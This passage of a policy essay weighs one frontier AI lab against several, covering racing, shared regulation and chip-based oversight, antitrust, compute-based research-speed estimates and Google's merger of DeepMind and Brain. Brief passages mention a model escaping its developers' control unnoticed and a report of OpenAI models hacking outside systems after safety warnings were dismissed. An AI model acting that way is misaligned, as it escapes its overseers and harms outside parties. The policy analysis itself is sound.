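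They care less about the number of projects than about how well the projects are designed. A single project with strong checks might be better than several badly regulated ones, and a well-regulated group of labs would be better than an unchecked monopoly. Their uncertainty about the number makes sense, because knowing it does little to predict which of these would result.

### One rival may pull far ahead

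Several labs limit each other only while they are roughly equal, and a company founded to balance a dominant rival has strong commercial reasons to become dominant itself. Brockman's argument about bad actors included the condition of rough equality, but OpenAI's founders did not intend to stay equal for long. In the same month that he worried about Google's chips, Sutskever wrote that OpenAI needed to "lock down an overwhelming hardware advantage". He hoped for exclusive access to a new type of chip, which would put the lab far ahead of the competition.

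AI could make one lab's lead permanent. Once models do most AI research, the lab with the best model may improve it faster than its rivals improve theirs, and the gap grows with each round. If the gap grows large enough, the leader has what strategists call a decisive strategic advantage, meaning nobody else could stop it from doing what it wanted. Power would then be as concentrated as if research had been deliberately placed in one lab, but without the public debate or legal limits that might have come with that decision.

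Hadshar and Davidson say they are very concerned about this, but they think governments could reduce the risk to a very low level. Outsiders could oversee how the leading lab trains and uses its models. The law could require the lab to sell cheap access to models nearly as good as its best. It could also require the lab to sell competitors the weights of any model trained with a tenth of the effective computation, a measure that counts improvements in method as well as raw computing power. Competitors could then avoid falling very far behind.

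These measures would help, but some have drawbacks. Every lab that buys a set of weights is another place they can be stolen from. The measures also need a government strong enough to make the leading lab obey and restrained enough not to take it over, so the public would depend on regulators at least as much as on rival labs. Even with all the measures in place, Forethought expects the leader to be hugely powerful.

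### Whether OpenAI started the race it feared

A more uncomfortable reply is that OpenAI's founders, who wanted to prevent one careless or tyrannical lab from winning, gave DeepMind a rival to race. *OpenAI makes humanity less safe*, an early critical post, argued that however dangerous DeepMind might have been on its own, a credible close competitor made it more dangerous. By publishing its results, OpenAI also helped other competitors to appear, some of which might care less about safety than either lab did.

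The emails partly support this. On the day of the launch, Altman told Musk he had heard that DeepMind would make "massive counteroffers" to everyone at OpenAI to try to kill it, and he suggested raising each person's pay by $100,000 to $200,000 a year. Musk soon called for "a high sense of urgency". So competition for researchers began immediately, although Altman was passing on a rumour about DeepMind's plans.

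The race in products began only with ChatGPT, seven years after OpenAI's launch. In December 2018, even Musk put OpenAI's chance of being relevant beside DeepMind and Google at "0%. Not 1%". This weakens the claim that founding OpenAI started the race. But ChatGPT was OpenAI's product, and without OpenAI the race might have come later or been less intense.

Competition might also have come from a company other than OpenAI. Facebook employed strong researchers and, by Sutskever's estimate, had 15,000 to 20,000 graphics chips in 2017, many times what OpenAI had. Altman's first email assumed that nobody could stop AI. If he was right, OpenAI's staying out would have left the field to Google and Facebook without ending competition. His critics can answer that a race between two rich companies in no great hurry would have been better than the one that followed, though neither side can prove its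 view.

Defenders of rivalry could accept some of the blame and still think the result better than a Google monopoly. They have a harder time saying when to stop adding labs. Musk feared Hassabis and helped start OpenAI. After he lost the argument over who would control it, he founded xAI in 2023 to compete with it. Each new lab could be a reasonable response to the last one and still leave everybody with less time.

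Around 2019, OpenAI offered Hassabis a joint venture that would have pooled some of its work on advanced AI with DeepMind's. He declined, according to four people familiar with the episode cited in a story carried by bdnews24 (2025). He may have disliked the terms, or distrusted OpenAI after what had happened in 2015. Whatever his reason, Hassabis wanted a single effort more than anyone, yet he turned down a chance to join forces with his main rival about three years before ChatGPT made the race much harder to stop.

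## The case for several labs under a common rule

Rival labs could slow down together without merging if they all had to obey the same limit. Mallaby concluded that governments should enforce safety standards on every lab, and Forethought's researchers thought the number of projects mattered less than how well they were designed. On this view, the important question is whether any lab can get ahead by skipping safety work.

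Supporters think a common rule would keep the advantages of rivalry. Competing labs would employ people able to spot each other's mistakes, and a government could buy from more than one supplier. The labs would also continue to bet on different methods, so one management's misjudgement would not hold everybody back. But under the rule, a lab would no longer fall behind by being careful, which is what people who want a single lab hope to achieve.

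### Why one lab's restraint is different

Suppose three labs expect to finish building AGI in 10, 12 and 14 months. If only the leader adds six months of safety testing, it finishes in month 16 and comes last. If all three add six months, they finish in months 16, 18 and 20, and the leader keeps its two-month lead.

Labs hurry partly because the winner can expect the most customers and money. They also hurry because a lab that rushes gets the full benefit of arriving early but bears only some of the added risk. In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, the economist Gan (2026) calls the part of that risk that falls on others the hazard externality. He studies a rule that fixes the share of its compute each lab may spend on making models more capable. In his model, one lab's restraint achieves much less than the same rule applied to every lab, because the others slow down only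 part of the way.

Somebody would still have to check that every lab ran its tests. If the lab due to finish in month 18 secretly skipped them, it would finish in month 12, four months ahead of the leader instead of two months behind. A lab can gain more by cheating when the rule adds more time.

### Permission to train

Under the strictest proposals, a public body would decide whether a lab could do a large training run. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) describes how governments could introduce this control in stages. Companies would first have to tell the government about a planned run. Later they would submit a safety case, a structured argument that the run was acceptably safe, as operators of nuclear power plants do. Eventually regulators could refuse permission, as they can for rocket launches and some dangerous biological experiments.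 Independent testers would examine the finished model, and regulators could block its release until the developer added safeguards.

Belfield would enforce this through chips. Governments would let a company gather the huge number of advanced chips needed for frontier training only if it accepted oversight. Auditors could check how data centres used those chips without seeing the work. One method is to send cryptographic puzzles to randomly chosen chips. A chip that does not return a solution in time may be being used for an undeclared training run. The labs would share a regulator and a limit, but keep their own staff, methods, weights and customers.

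Regulators cannot measure what a model can do before it exists, so Belfield would use the amount of computation as a stand-in, with extra scrutiny above 10²⁶ operations. He expected that threshold to rise as training runs grew. He also warned that his proposals would be much less compelling if labs found significantly better algorithms. Labs have kept finding such algorithms, so a threshold that only rises could miss some of the most capable models. Regulators might do better to oversee any company with enough compute to reach the frontier.

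An approval body could also address the urn argument, because it could limit the number of new systems no matter how many labs there were. It could turn down a careless lab and let a careful one go ahead.

*A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, from If Anyone Builds It, would give an international body the power to authorise AI development. If a developer exceeded the treaty's limits without authorisation, states would assume it was trying to build superintelligence, meaning AI capable of planning and carrying out the destruction of humanity. The developer could not defend itself by saying it had meant to build something harmless. A body with that much power would be closer to a singleton in Bostrom's sense than most single labs, at least over AI.

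Regulation can also be combined with a single project. Belfield suggests that the United States and its allies might eventually bring frontier training runs into one public-private partnership. A more limited version would share only pre-training, the first and most expensive stage, and leave later stages to separate companies.

### OpenAI's promise to help a rival

In its Charter, a 2018 statement of principles, OpenAI said it was worried about a late race to AGI "without time for adequate safety precautions". It promised to "stop competing with and start assisting" a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" that came close to building AGI first. *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (Felstead, 2025) cites the clause as evidence that the labs themselves recognise the danger of racing.

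The two labs would share nothing until that moment. OpenAI would then work to help the other lab, so the result would be closer to a single-lab effort than to a common rule. This arrangement resembles Hassabis's hope that labs would compete for years and pool their work at the end.

The problem is that OpenAI would decide when to start helping a competitor. The Charter gives a better-than-even chance of success within two years as a typical trigger, but leaves the details to case-by-case agreements. OpenAI would have to declare a competitor both ahead and trustworthy while its own investors were paying it to win. Its founders started the company because they did not trust the lab that was then ahead. The clause also gives little guidance if two labs are level, as Parekh judged OpenAI and Anthropic to be in November 2026. The other lab would also have to want the help, and Hassabis did not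 want it when OpenAI offered DeepMind a joint venture.

### Joint safety research and antitrust law

Labs could instead pool only their safety work. Felstead's suggestions include testing each other's models, reporting accidents and near misses to each other, exchanging alignment methods, and sharing compute for safety tests. Each lab would keep its products and its research on making models more capable.

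Labs already do some of this. In 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic published the results of a pilot exercise in which they tested each other's models. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI belong to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry non-profit that funds independent safety research. Its members also have a voluntary arrangement for sharing information, though Felstead found very few public details of how it works.

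American antitrust law makes closer cooperation risky because it restricts what competitors may agree among themselves. Felstead considers four possible problems: limiting output, fixing prices, dividing up the market and sharing commercially sensitive information. Two labs that share a test for whether a model can help make a bioweapon are unlikely to run into any of these. Felstead also suggests that labs promise to stop development when a model crosses a danger threshold. That agreement would do the most to slow a race, but it looks much more like a cartel limiting output.

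Even an unfounded fear of prosecution can deter companies from coordinating on safety. Until 2024 the two federal antitrust agencies had joint guidelines accepting that competitors sometimes need to collaborate. That year Anthropic asked the government to explain which kinds of safety coordination the law allows. Felstead wants regulators to issue such guidance, and suggests that Congress could protect some kinds of cooperation through safe harbours modelled on existing laws for information sharing and joint research.

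One such law is the National Cooperative Research and Production Act. As Gan notes, the Justice Department judges qualifying joint ventures and standards work under a "rule of reason", weighing their benefits against the harm to competition. Gan would treat standards for safety and pace differently from agreements on prices or output, but he does not claim to show that an exemption would be harmless. If the exemption were too broad, three companies could hold back a cheaper product and call the delay a safety measure. Requiring them to publish their agreements would make that harder.

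### Hassabis's standards body

Constantin compared Hassabis's proposed body, which would vet models before release, to FINRA, the private organisation that polices American stockbrokers. FINRA writes rules, inspects firms and can fine or expel them, while a government agency supervises it. FINRA has real power because the law requires most brokerages that deal with the public to belong to it. Hassabis's body would need a similar legal requirement, or a lab that disliked a decision could leave.

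Labs would share examiners and a pass mark but remain separate businesses. Industry funding might let the examining body hire people who would otherwise work for the labs. It would also make the body dependent on the companies it judges, which is a good reason to have a government agency supervise it.

Vetting before release would not catch every danger. A lab could train a model, use it internally for months and never ask to release it. If the model escaped its developers' control, or a thief stole its weights, the examiners might not know that it existed. Approval before training, which Belfield proposes, would come early enough to prevent this. Constantin described a power to coordinate a slowdown, and Hassabis's body could come closer to a common rule by using it.

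### What the labs have agreed to so far

The EU's AI Act already requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to evaluate them, reduce serious risks and report what they find. Felstead credits the Act with raising minimum safety practices in a coordinated way, but the law does not limit how fast anyone develops AI.

The United States relies on voluntary agreements. In August 2026 officials met OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and others at the White House and settled on a framework that the government did not publish. Nolan (2026) reports in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy* that smaller labs were unhappy about this. The following month Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026), an advocacy group, urged President Trump to publish the framework. The secrecy is a serious problem for a common rule because labs cannot follow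 rules they have not seen.

On 29 September six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence: Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia. "Super intelligence" is Trump's preferred name for AI in general, as Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026), in *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord*, explain. The document is one page long. Each company agrees to have:

- internal controls that monitor its models' capabilities and alignment, in areas such as cybersecurity and biological and chemical threats;
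- an internal team that makes sure the controls work;
- an independent outside auditor or evaluator;
- an independent committee of the board that oversees the results.

The companies also agree to meet regularly to set safety standards. They write that they are "committed to doing this" and that over time "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations". The accord contains no penalties, no requirement to publish the audits and no limit on how fast labs train new models. Gan concludes that the accord may reduce risk by making labs put more effort into safety, but that each lab would still gain as much as before from speeding up.

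Trump called the accord "morally binding". Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive and the industry's most prominent advocate of slowing down, called it only "a start" (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*). Trump also plans a ten-person board to oversee AI safety (The Straits Times, 2026, *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion*). Auditors and an oversight board would help enforce a common rule, but so far there is no limit on the speed of AI development for them to enforce.

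Rivals might find it easier to agree on something narrower. Suppose two labs' models found weaknesses in cryptography, the mathematics that protects messages and payments. The labs could agree to restrict access to the findings, because the danger would be specific and neither lab would need to publish them to sell its products. They would lose far more by slowing the development of their best models. The agreement would bind only the labs that made it, though, and others might find the same weaknesses.

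### Whether the rule would hold

Voluntary promises are easiest to keep when they require little sacrifice. On the day of the accord, The New York Times reported that OpenAI's executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. OpenAI employees were therefore already raising the kind of problem that the accord's internal teams are supposed to catch. In *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, Duball quotes Alex Pascal, who runs a research centre on technology and society, as arguing that only legal liability, regulation and a change in the race itself would reduce the risks. Duball also notes that no one announced any means of enforcement.

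Most defenders of a common rule would agree, and say this is why it should become law. OpenAI itself published a blueprint for federal regulation in June 2026. Khan (2026) says in *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* that the blueprint would write recent and pending state laws into federal law. Voluntary audits could also give Congress a tested system to copy. But a compulsory accord would still not cover speed, and when the accord was signed, Duball described Trump as opposed to federal legislation and Congress as deadlocked.

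A law also needs people who can apply it. Trump told reporters it was very hard for an outsider to "get into these models" because they are so complex. The Institute for Progress, a think tank, wants Congress to give the government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation at least $84 million a year. Felstead cites a report that Meta offered one engineer a pay package of more than $200 million to leave Apple, and hired him. Even if that pay was spread over several years, a regulator would struggle to compete for staff.

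Regulators do not need to be able to build a frontier model to oversee one. If a lab has to argue that its training run is safe, officials can refuse permission when the argument is poor. They can also ask a rival lab's scientists to look for faults, which they could not do if there were only one lab. Those scientists might exaggerate the problems they find, so officials would need enough expertise to judge their claims. The scientists might also learn their competitor's secrets.

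An American rule would not stop Chinese companies from developing AI as fast as they could, and the United States has shown little interest in a worldwide rule. At a summit in India in February 2026, the head of the American delegation spoke of rejecting global governance of AI, according to the White House's *U.S. Promotes AI Adoption, Sovereignty, and Exports at India AI Impact Summit* (2026). But a single American lab would have the same foreign rivals, so foreign competition is not a reason to prefer one.

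Belfield again proposes using chips. An international agency would certify each country's regulation, and countries without certification could not import the most advanced chips. The supply chain makes this more practical because many of its steps depend on one to three companies, whereas each of the controlled goods used in nuclear technology has 6 to 59 manufacturers. The threat would become weaker as China learned to make better chips itself. The United States would also have to accept inspections of its labs, because other countries would have little reason to submit to an agency that exempted the leading developers.

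## Does pooling research speed it up?

A shared rule would slow research on purpose. Merging the leading labs might slow it or speed it up, depending on whether the gain from shared chips would outweigh the loss of independent attempts.

### What three times the chips would buy

In the model of competing labs that Gan published in November 2026, one equation sets how quickly a lab improves its AI:

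dF/dt = φ(F) × √(xK)

F is capability, K is the lab's compute, and x is the share of it used for research. φ(F) is the productivity of research, which rises as better models help with the work. Because of the square root, a lab needs four times the compute to progress twice as fast.

Gan applies this to the period from when AI can automate machine-learning engineering to when it surpasses human scientists in every field. Gan assumes that three equal labs, each putting half their compute into research, would take 18 months to get from the first point to the second. The 18-month figure comes from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and Gan treats it as an illustration rather than an estimate.

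Gan gives every lab its own compute and never merges labs, so the following calculation is not in the paper. If the three labs pooled their chips and nothing else changed, the merged lab would have three times the compute of each original lab. At any given level of capability, it would work √3 (about 1.73) times as fast as each of them did.

Compute doubles every six months in the model, so its square root doubles every twelve. That makes the research effort a lab accumulates in T months proportional to 2^(T/12) − 1, which comes to 1.83 after 18 months. The merged lab has done as much when 2^(T/12) − 1 reaches 1.83 ÷ 1.73, or 1.06, and that takes about 12.5 months. (The productivity term depends only on the capability reached, so it is the same in both cases and drops out.)

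The merger therefore saves five and a half of the 18 months. If the stock of chips were fixed, the period would shrink to 10.4 months, but the stock is growing, and a lab that finishes early doesn't use the chips that would have arrived later. By the same calculation, a period that would have taken 36 months without the merger would take 28 with it.

The main assumption is that nothing else changes. A merged lab with no rivals might use more of its compute to serve customers. If it cut the share for research from a half to a sixth, it would have only as much research compute as one of the old labs, and the period would last 18 months again. In Gan's model, each lab puts 50% of its compute into research when it has two rivals, but 11% when it has one.

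The merged lab might also be badly run. Companies differ in whom they promote, how they prepare training data and how soon they give up on a failing experiment. With several labs, the best-run one determines how fast research advances. After a merger, that depends on a single management, good or bad. If extra meetings and approvals made the merged lab's research 42% less productive, they would cancel the whole gain from the extra chips.

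Labs can also get more chips without merging. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the industry, thinks the best-resourced frontier developers together probably hold less than half of the world's AI compute. For now, a lab with money can buy or rent some of the rest. Epoch AI expects the top labs to hold a much larger share within a few years, after which their growth would depend more on how many chips the world produces. Pooling would be more useful then, because one lab could expand quickly only by taking chips that would otherwise go to another.

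### Chips and ideas

Better methods have improved models more than additional chips have. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote that algorithmic progress, meaning methods that get more out of the same compute, had accounted for most of the growth in capabilities in recent years. According to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026), most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026, including some that set performance records, took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train.

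In Kaplan's figures, the older models Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet were almost equally good at predicting text after the first stage of training, but they scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's own index of capabilities. Most of the difference came from reinforcement learning, a later stage that rewards a model for succeeding at tasks. The pattern is similar for OpenAI's models. GPT-4.5 did better than o3 after the first stage but scored 137 on the index, against o3's 149. These comparisons are rough, because the companies measure the first stage on different text and Anthropic did not test every model in the same way. Reinforcement learning also uses compute, so the figures do not neatly separate the effect of better ideas from that of more chips.

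If methods matter this much, a merged lab might gain more from sharing its members' secrets than from sharing their chips. There is some evidence that the secrets are valuable. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), by METR, which evaluates frontier models, examines how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it was removing "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". Anthropic evidently believes that it knows things its competitors do not, and they may well believe the same of themselves.

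Labs could pool their findings by publishing them, without merging. In Gan's model, though, labs that published every finding immediately would slow down, because none could get ahead by working faster.

Kaplan also called compute perhaps the most important resource for AI research. This is consistent with the rest of his argument, since labs discover better methods by running experiments, and experiments need chips. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a formula by the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt that has both ingredients:

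software progress ∝ (labour)^0.55 × (research compute)^0.45

Labour includes the work that AI does. The exponent on compute is close to Gan's square root, so tripling the chips alone would multiply the pace by 1.64 instead of 1.73. But a merger would also bring in the other labs' researchers. The exponents add up to one, so tripling both compute and labour would triple the pace, and Gan's 18 months would shrink to a little over eight. That figure is closer to an upper limit than a forecast, because it assumes that one organisation can find equally useful work for three times as many people.

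Economists do not know how well researchers and compute can substitute for each other. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, estimated this from AI companies' spending as the price of compute fell relative to wages. They measured the elasticity of substitution, which is zero if extra researchers are useless without extra compute and high if a lab can easily replace one with the other. Their estimate was 2.58 when they counted compute itself and about zero when they counted the experiments near frontier size that a lab could afford. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) calls the findings inconclusive.

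The disagreement matters less for a merger than for a lab that only hires people, since a merger adds both researchers and compute, but it still affects the size of the gain. If useful experiments must be nearly as large as the frontier model, and the merged lab uses its chips to train a much larger model, it will not be able to run three times as many experiments. According to *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, one of the cheaper ways to find out is to ask research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both. Asking about both is nearly the same as asking what two equal labs would gain by merging.

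A larger lab may also get more from its ideas. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, describes methods that help little in small training runs but a lot in large ones. In his example, which uses invented numbers, a design called mixture of experts makes training 1.1 times as efficient in a small run and four times as efficient in one 100,000 times larger. A merged lab could do larger runs, so it might benefit from such methods sooner.

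### Three attempts instead of one

Anson Ho of Epoch AI thinks a few changes probably drove most of the gains from better algorithms, according to a summary of his work in the newsletter *Monday AI Radar #15*. If he is right, a lab that misses one of these changes loses a great deal, so it helps to have several labs looking for them.

Suppose three labs each try a different approach, and each approach has a 30% chance of working. If the outcomes are independent, all three fail 34% of the time (0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7), so there is a 66% chance that at least one works. A single lab that tries only one approach has a 30% chance.

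In 1961, the economist Richard Nelson argued for parallel research using an example about fighter aircraft, which Scherer (2011) describes in *Parallel R&D Paths Revisited*. In the example, building and testing a prototype costs $10 million and takes 20 months. The design has a 40% chance of being good, in which case finishing it costs another $50 million and takes another 20 months. If the design is poor, finishing it costs $100 million and takes 50 months.

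With a single prototype, the air force can expect to spend $90 million and wait 58 months. With two, it can develop the better design, and the expected cost falls to $88 million and the wait to about 51 months. A third cuts the wait to about 46 months but raises the cost to about $91 million. Nelson assumed that each month of delay cost the air force $1 million, which made three the best number of prototypes.

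Parallel work is not always worth the money. In *The Economics of Parallel R and D Efforts*, Nelson (1959) recommended it most clearly when the advance sought was large, nobody knew which design was best, and prototypes were cheap compared with the whole system. AGI is a large advance and people disagree about how to build it, but it is less clear whether prototypes are cheap. Labs usually try ideas on small models first, but a small model may make the kind of method Davidson describes look worse than it is. A fair test might then cost nearly as much as a frontier model, and few labs could afford many of those.

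### One lab can make several attempts

Nelson's argument is about the number of approaches, and one organisation can pursue several. In 1942 the American authorities backed five ways of producing fissile material, the enriched uranium or plutonium that an atomic bomb needs. They expected each to cost about $100 million. Four went into production.

They were right to hedge. By Scherer's account, the ranking of the methods changed several times between 1940 and 1943. In December 1941 the favourites were gaseous diffusion and the centrifuge, two ways of enriching uranium. The centrifuge proved too difficult, and the authorities cancelled its production plant less than a year later. Gaseous diffusion, combined with electromagnetic separation, supplied the uranium for the Hiroshima bomb. If the project had relied on the centrifuge alone, it would have lost a lot of time.

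So a single lab could have the same 66% chance as three rivals if its managers keep all three approaches going and the approaches are really different. Neither condition is guaranteed. Scherer points out that one organisation may favour certain broad approaches, so that its attempts tend to succeed or fail together. If all three approaches depend on the same assumption, the chance that at least one works falls to 30%. If there is an even chance that they share an assumption, the figure is 48%.

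DeepMind misjudged language models and OpenAI bet on them instead, which shows how this can go wrong. Google had a second AI lab at the time, so having two teams under one owner did not prevent the mistake. But rival labs are not fully independent either, because they hire each other's researchers and nearly all build on transformers. Three rivals therefore probably have less than a 66% chance too.

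A single lab can more easily avoid repeating work. Scherer simulated research as throwing darts at a board with 100 cells, each with a different payoff. When 100 darts landed at random, about 36 hit a cell that another had already hit and earned nothing extra. Managers who can see every team's plans can move some teams to other work, which rival labs can't coordinate if they keep their plans secret. Teams in one lab can also learn from each other as they go, which makes parallel work more productive.

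The merged lab could also try one approach at a time. In Nelson's example, the air force would build a prototype, start again if the design was poor, and make at most three attempts. Scherer calculates an expected cost of $80.4 million and a wait of 65.7 months, which is about $10 million cheaper but 19 months slower than building three prototypes at once. A lab without rivals could accept this delay, which might be too risky for a lab that had them.

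A merged lab cannot have both gains in full, however it organises itself. If it divides its chips equally among three approaches, each team gets no more than it would have had in a separate lab. To work 1.73 times as fast, the lab has to use all its chips on one approach, which leaves it with one attempt. The sensible compromise, which Nelson recommended to the air force, is to run parallel projects in the early, cheap stages and then a single large effort. That suggests pooling would speed research up most once people knew which method worked, and could slow it down if done earlier. Hassabis also wants labs to combine late, though his reason is safety.

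### Monopoly and innovation

Whether one lab would run several approaches depends partly on its incentives. Economists have long disagreed about whether monopolies innovate more than competing companies. Joseph Schumpeter argued in 1942 that large companies with some protection from competition could afford ambitious research and expect to keep the rewards. Kenneth Arrow replied in 1962 that a monopolist has less to gain from an invention because it already earns money from the product the invention would replace.

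Suppose a new AI model would earn $15 billion a year and replace an old one that earns $10 billion. A company with no competitors owns both, so it gains only $5 billion a year from the new model. A newcomer gains the full $15 billion.

Schumpeter's argument seems to suit an industry with such high costs, but OpenAI and Anthropic have raised enormous sums without a monopoly. Arrow's fits DeepMind's history better, since the lab was not very worried about OpenAI until ChatGPT threatened Google's business. But both theories are about companies that want profits, so they apply less to a government project, or to the secluded research centre Hassabis imagined, whose staff would want to build AGI whether or not it replaced an older product.

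Philippe Aghion and four co-authors tested the relationship between competition and innovation in 2005, using data on listed British companies in 17 industries from 1973 to 1994. They measured competition by how thin profit margins were, and innovation by patents, weighted by how often later patents cited them. Innovation was highest at moderate levels of competition and lower at both extremes. Their explanation is that evenly matched companies innovate to escape competition, while companies far behind give up because catching up would earn them little.

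On this theory, merging closely matched labs would remove a strong reason to innovate, while merging a leader with a distant follower would matter much less. But the study compared ordinary industries with more or less competition, and did not follow one whose companies all merged into a single research group. Its measures also suit AI badly, because frontier labs spend far more than they earn and keep many of their best methods secret instead of patenting them.

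Bell Labs is a closer comparison. It was the research arm of the Bell System, the American telephone monopoly. Its scientists invented the transistor in 1947, which shows that a monopoly's laboratory can do outstanding research. In 1956 Bell settled an antitrust case by agreeing to license all its existing patents free of charge, including those unrelated to telephones, and it kept its monopoly.

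*How Antitrust Enforcement Can Spur Innovation* (Watzinger, Fackler and colleagues, 2020) compared later inventions that built on Bell's patents with those that built on closely matched patents from other companies, which the settlement did not affect. Innovation based on Bell's work rose and stayed higher, but only outside telecommunications. The increase was 17% in the 2017 working paper, and young and small companies accounted for most of it. Free patents did not help within telecommunications, probably because Bell still dominated the market for telephone equipment. A company could now use Bell's inventions but would have struggled to sell the result.

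The study measured what outsiders invented, so it does not show whether Bell's own scientists would have worked faster in three separate laboratories. It does suggest that a single AI lab could hold back everyone else's research by keeping its methods secret, and that a duty to share them would help most in fields where the lab did not compete. Sharing would be harder for an AI lab than it was for Bell. Bell's patents already described its inventions publicly, so Bell only had to let others use them, while an AI lab would have to reveal methods it had kept secret. A small company that learned how to train a frontier model would still need the chips to do it.

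## What Google's merger of its two labs shows about speed

Google has tried concentration on a small scale. It owned two large AI labs, DeepMind in London and Google Brain in California, until it merged them in April 2023. The merger removed no outside rival, so it tests only the narrowest version of "one lab", in which a single company combines its own teams. But the two labs had worked in very different ways, and the merged lab has had more than three years to show whether it is faster.

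### Strike teams and free exploration

DeepMind normally let its researchers follow their own ideas, but at a chosen moment it suspended that work and put everyone into a "strike team" with a defined goal and one shared body of code. TBPN Digest's *Sebastian Mallaby on 'The Infinity Machine'* (2026), a summary of an interview with Hassabis's biographer, describes this method, which Hassabis brought from making video games. DeepMind used it for AlphaGo, the program that beat one of the world's best Go players in 2016, and again for AlphaFold.

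The method is close to what Nelson recommended to the air force, which was to make many cheap attempts and then one expensive effort, except that a manager has to decide when to switch. Switching too early commits everyone to a weak approach, and switching too late wastes months. AlphaGo and AlphaFold made the decision easier than usual because each had a clear score. A Go program wins or loses, and scientists can compare a predicted protein with a measured one.

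Google Brain had no equivalent of the strike team. Jeff Dean, one of its founders, also started Google's programme to design its own AI chips, called TPUs, so Brain's researchers had access to a lot of computing power and more freedom to decide how to use it. In 2017 some of them, with colleagues elsewhere at Google, published the transformer, the design behind nearly every chatbot since. Noam Shazeer, whom the interviewer Dwarkesh Patel calls "the single person most responsible for the current AI revolution", was one of its eight inventors.

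### Why DeepMind was slow to use the transformer

Most earlier language models read a sentence one word at a time, so each step had to wait for the one before. A transformer compares all the words with each other at once, so many chips can share the work. That made it practical to train much larger models on much more text. Google's researchers designed the transformer for translation and published the design, so OpenAI could read it as soon as DeepMind could. In 2018 OpenAI released GPT, a transformer trained to predict the next word in thousands of books. It released much larger successors in 2019 and 2020. DeepMind published nothing comparable until the end of 2021, although it had the same owner as the transformer's inventors.

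Hassabis's own explanation is that he misjudged how well the method would work on language. The mistake is understandable, because DeepMind had made its name with agents that learn by trial and error in games, and a model that had only read text must have looked like an unlikely route to general intelligence. According to Mallaby, Hassabis has said several times that building Gemini is no longer a distraction from AGI research, which suggests that he once thought such work was. Even in August 2026, Dan Shipper, who runs an AI subscription service, thought Hassabis cared more about research directions such as world models, which simulate physical surroundings, than about catching up on coding (quoted in Axios' *Google's AI leadership shuffle*).

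The strike teams probably made the misjudgement more damaging. When a lab's best people are all working towards a goal its head has chosen, an approach he underrates is left to everyone else. OpenAI also worked on more than language, and spent part of the same period training agents to play a video game. But Sutskever already believed that hardware would decide the contest, and a design that kept improving with more chips fit that belief.

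Two sources give different reasons why Google did not release a chatbot first. According to TBPN Digest, Google had working prototypes in 2022 but held them back for fear that their false statements would damage its reputation for reliable information. In *Gemini is Cooked but GCP is Cooking*, a report from the semiconductor research firm SemiAnalysis, Kan, Brookhart and colleagues (2026) say that DeepMind had a chatbot a year before ChatGPT, and that Google would not release it because it might disrupt the company's main business. OpenAI had no search engine to protect. On either account, having two labs gave Google two chances to invent something, but the same executives decided whether to sell it.

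### Putting the labs together

The case for merging was that Google's two labs were splitting chips and people that both needed. Dean recalled on the Latent Space podcast that he had written a one-page memo arguing that "we were being stupid by fragmenting our resources".

In Mallaby's account, the merger worked even though many people expected it to fail. The labs were eight time zones apart, had different habits, and had to combine while OpenAI was pulling ahead. Mallaby thinks the merger worked largely because Hassabis applied the strike-team method to both groups, taking researchers off their own projects to work on shared code. Mallaby also credits Pichai, who took responsibility for the enormous spending on compute and left Hassabis free to concentrate on the science.

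After announcing the merger, Google took about a year and a half to put its research, models and main product under one manager. It released the first Gemini models in December 2023, but teams elsewhere in the company were still building models of their own. In April 2024 Pichai moved all of those teams into Google DeepMind, along with the Responsible AI team, as *Google squashes AI teams together in push for fresh models* (2024) reported. According to Neowin's *Google moves Gemini app team under DeepMind to better compete with OpenAI*, he transferred the app team from another part of Google later that year so that researchers would get user feedback sooner and the app would get new models sooner.

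Gemini 3 was the first Gemini model to put Google ahead, in November 2025, thirty-one months after the merger. *How stalled models, missed deadlines, and staff burnout led to the unraveling* (Nolan, 2026) reports that it outperformed all its rivals. OpenAI declared a "code red", an internal emergency, because Gemini was gaining users quickly and scoring better. Google had declared its own code red over ChatGPT three years earlier.

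Thirty-one months is a respectable time to overtake a leader that was also moving fast, but two separate labs might not have taken longer. Anthropic reached the frontier in the same period without a merger. Google also had a much stronger reason to hurry after ChatGPT than before it, and more money to spend than any start-up.

### Three missed dates

Google lost its short lead more gradually than some accounts suggest. Glia's *Frontier Models Benchmark Comparison* (2026) shows Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro still tied with OpenAI's GPT-5.4 in March 2026 on the combined score published by the testing company Artificial Analysis. By June, Google's best models often ranked outside the top five on various leaderboards, behind the American leaders and Chinese labs such as Zhipu AI and MiniMax (Fortune, 2026). By early September, its best model had slipped to tenth on the Artificial Analysis index (Fortune,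 2026).

Gemini 3.5 Pro was supposed to prevent this. In May, Pichai promised it for June, but Google missed that date and another in mid-July, and still hadn't released it at the start of August. Nolan counts three missed deadlines. In the meantime, Google produced several smaller, cheaper models under the name Flash. It threw out several internal versions of 3.5 Pro, and *Google unveils long-awaited Gemini 4* (Mills, 2026) confirms that it never released the model.

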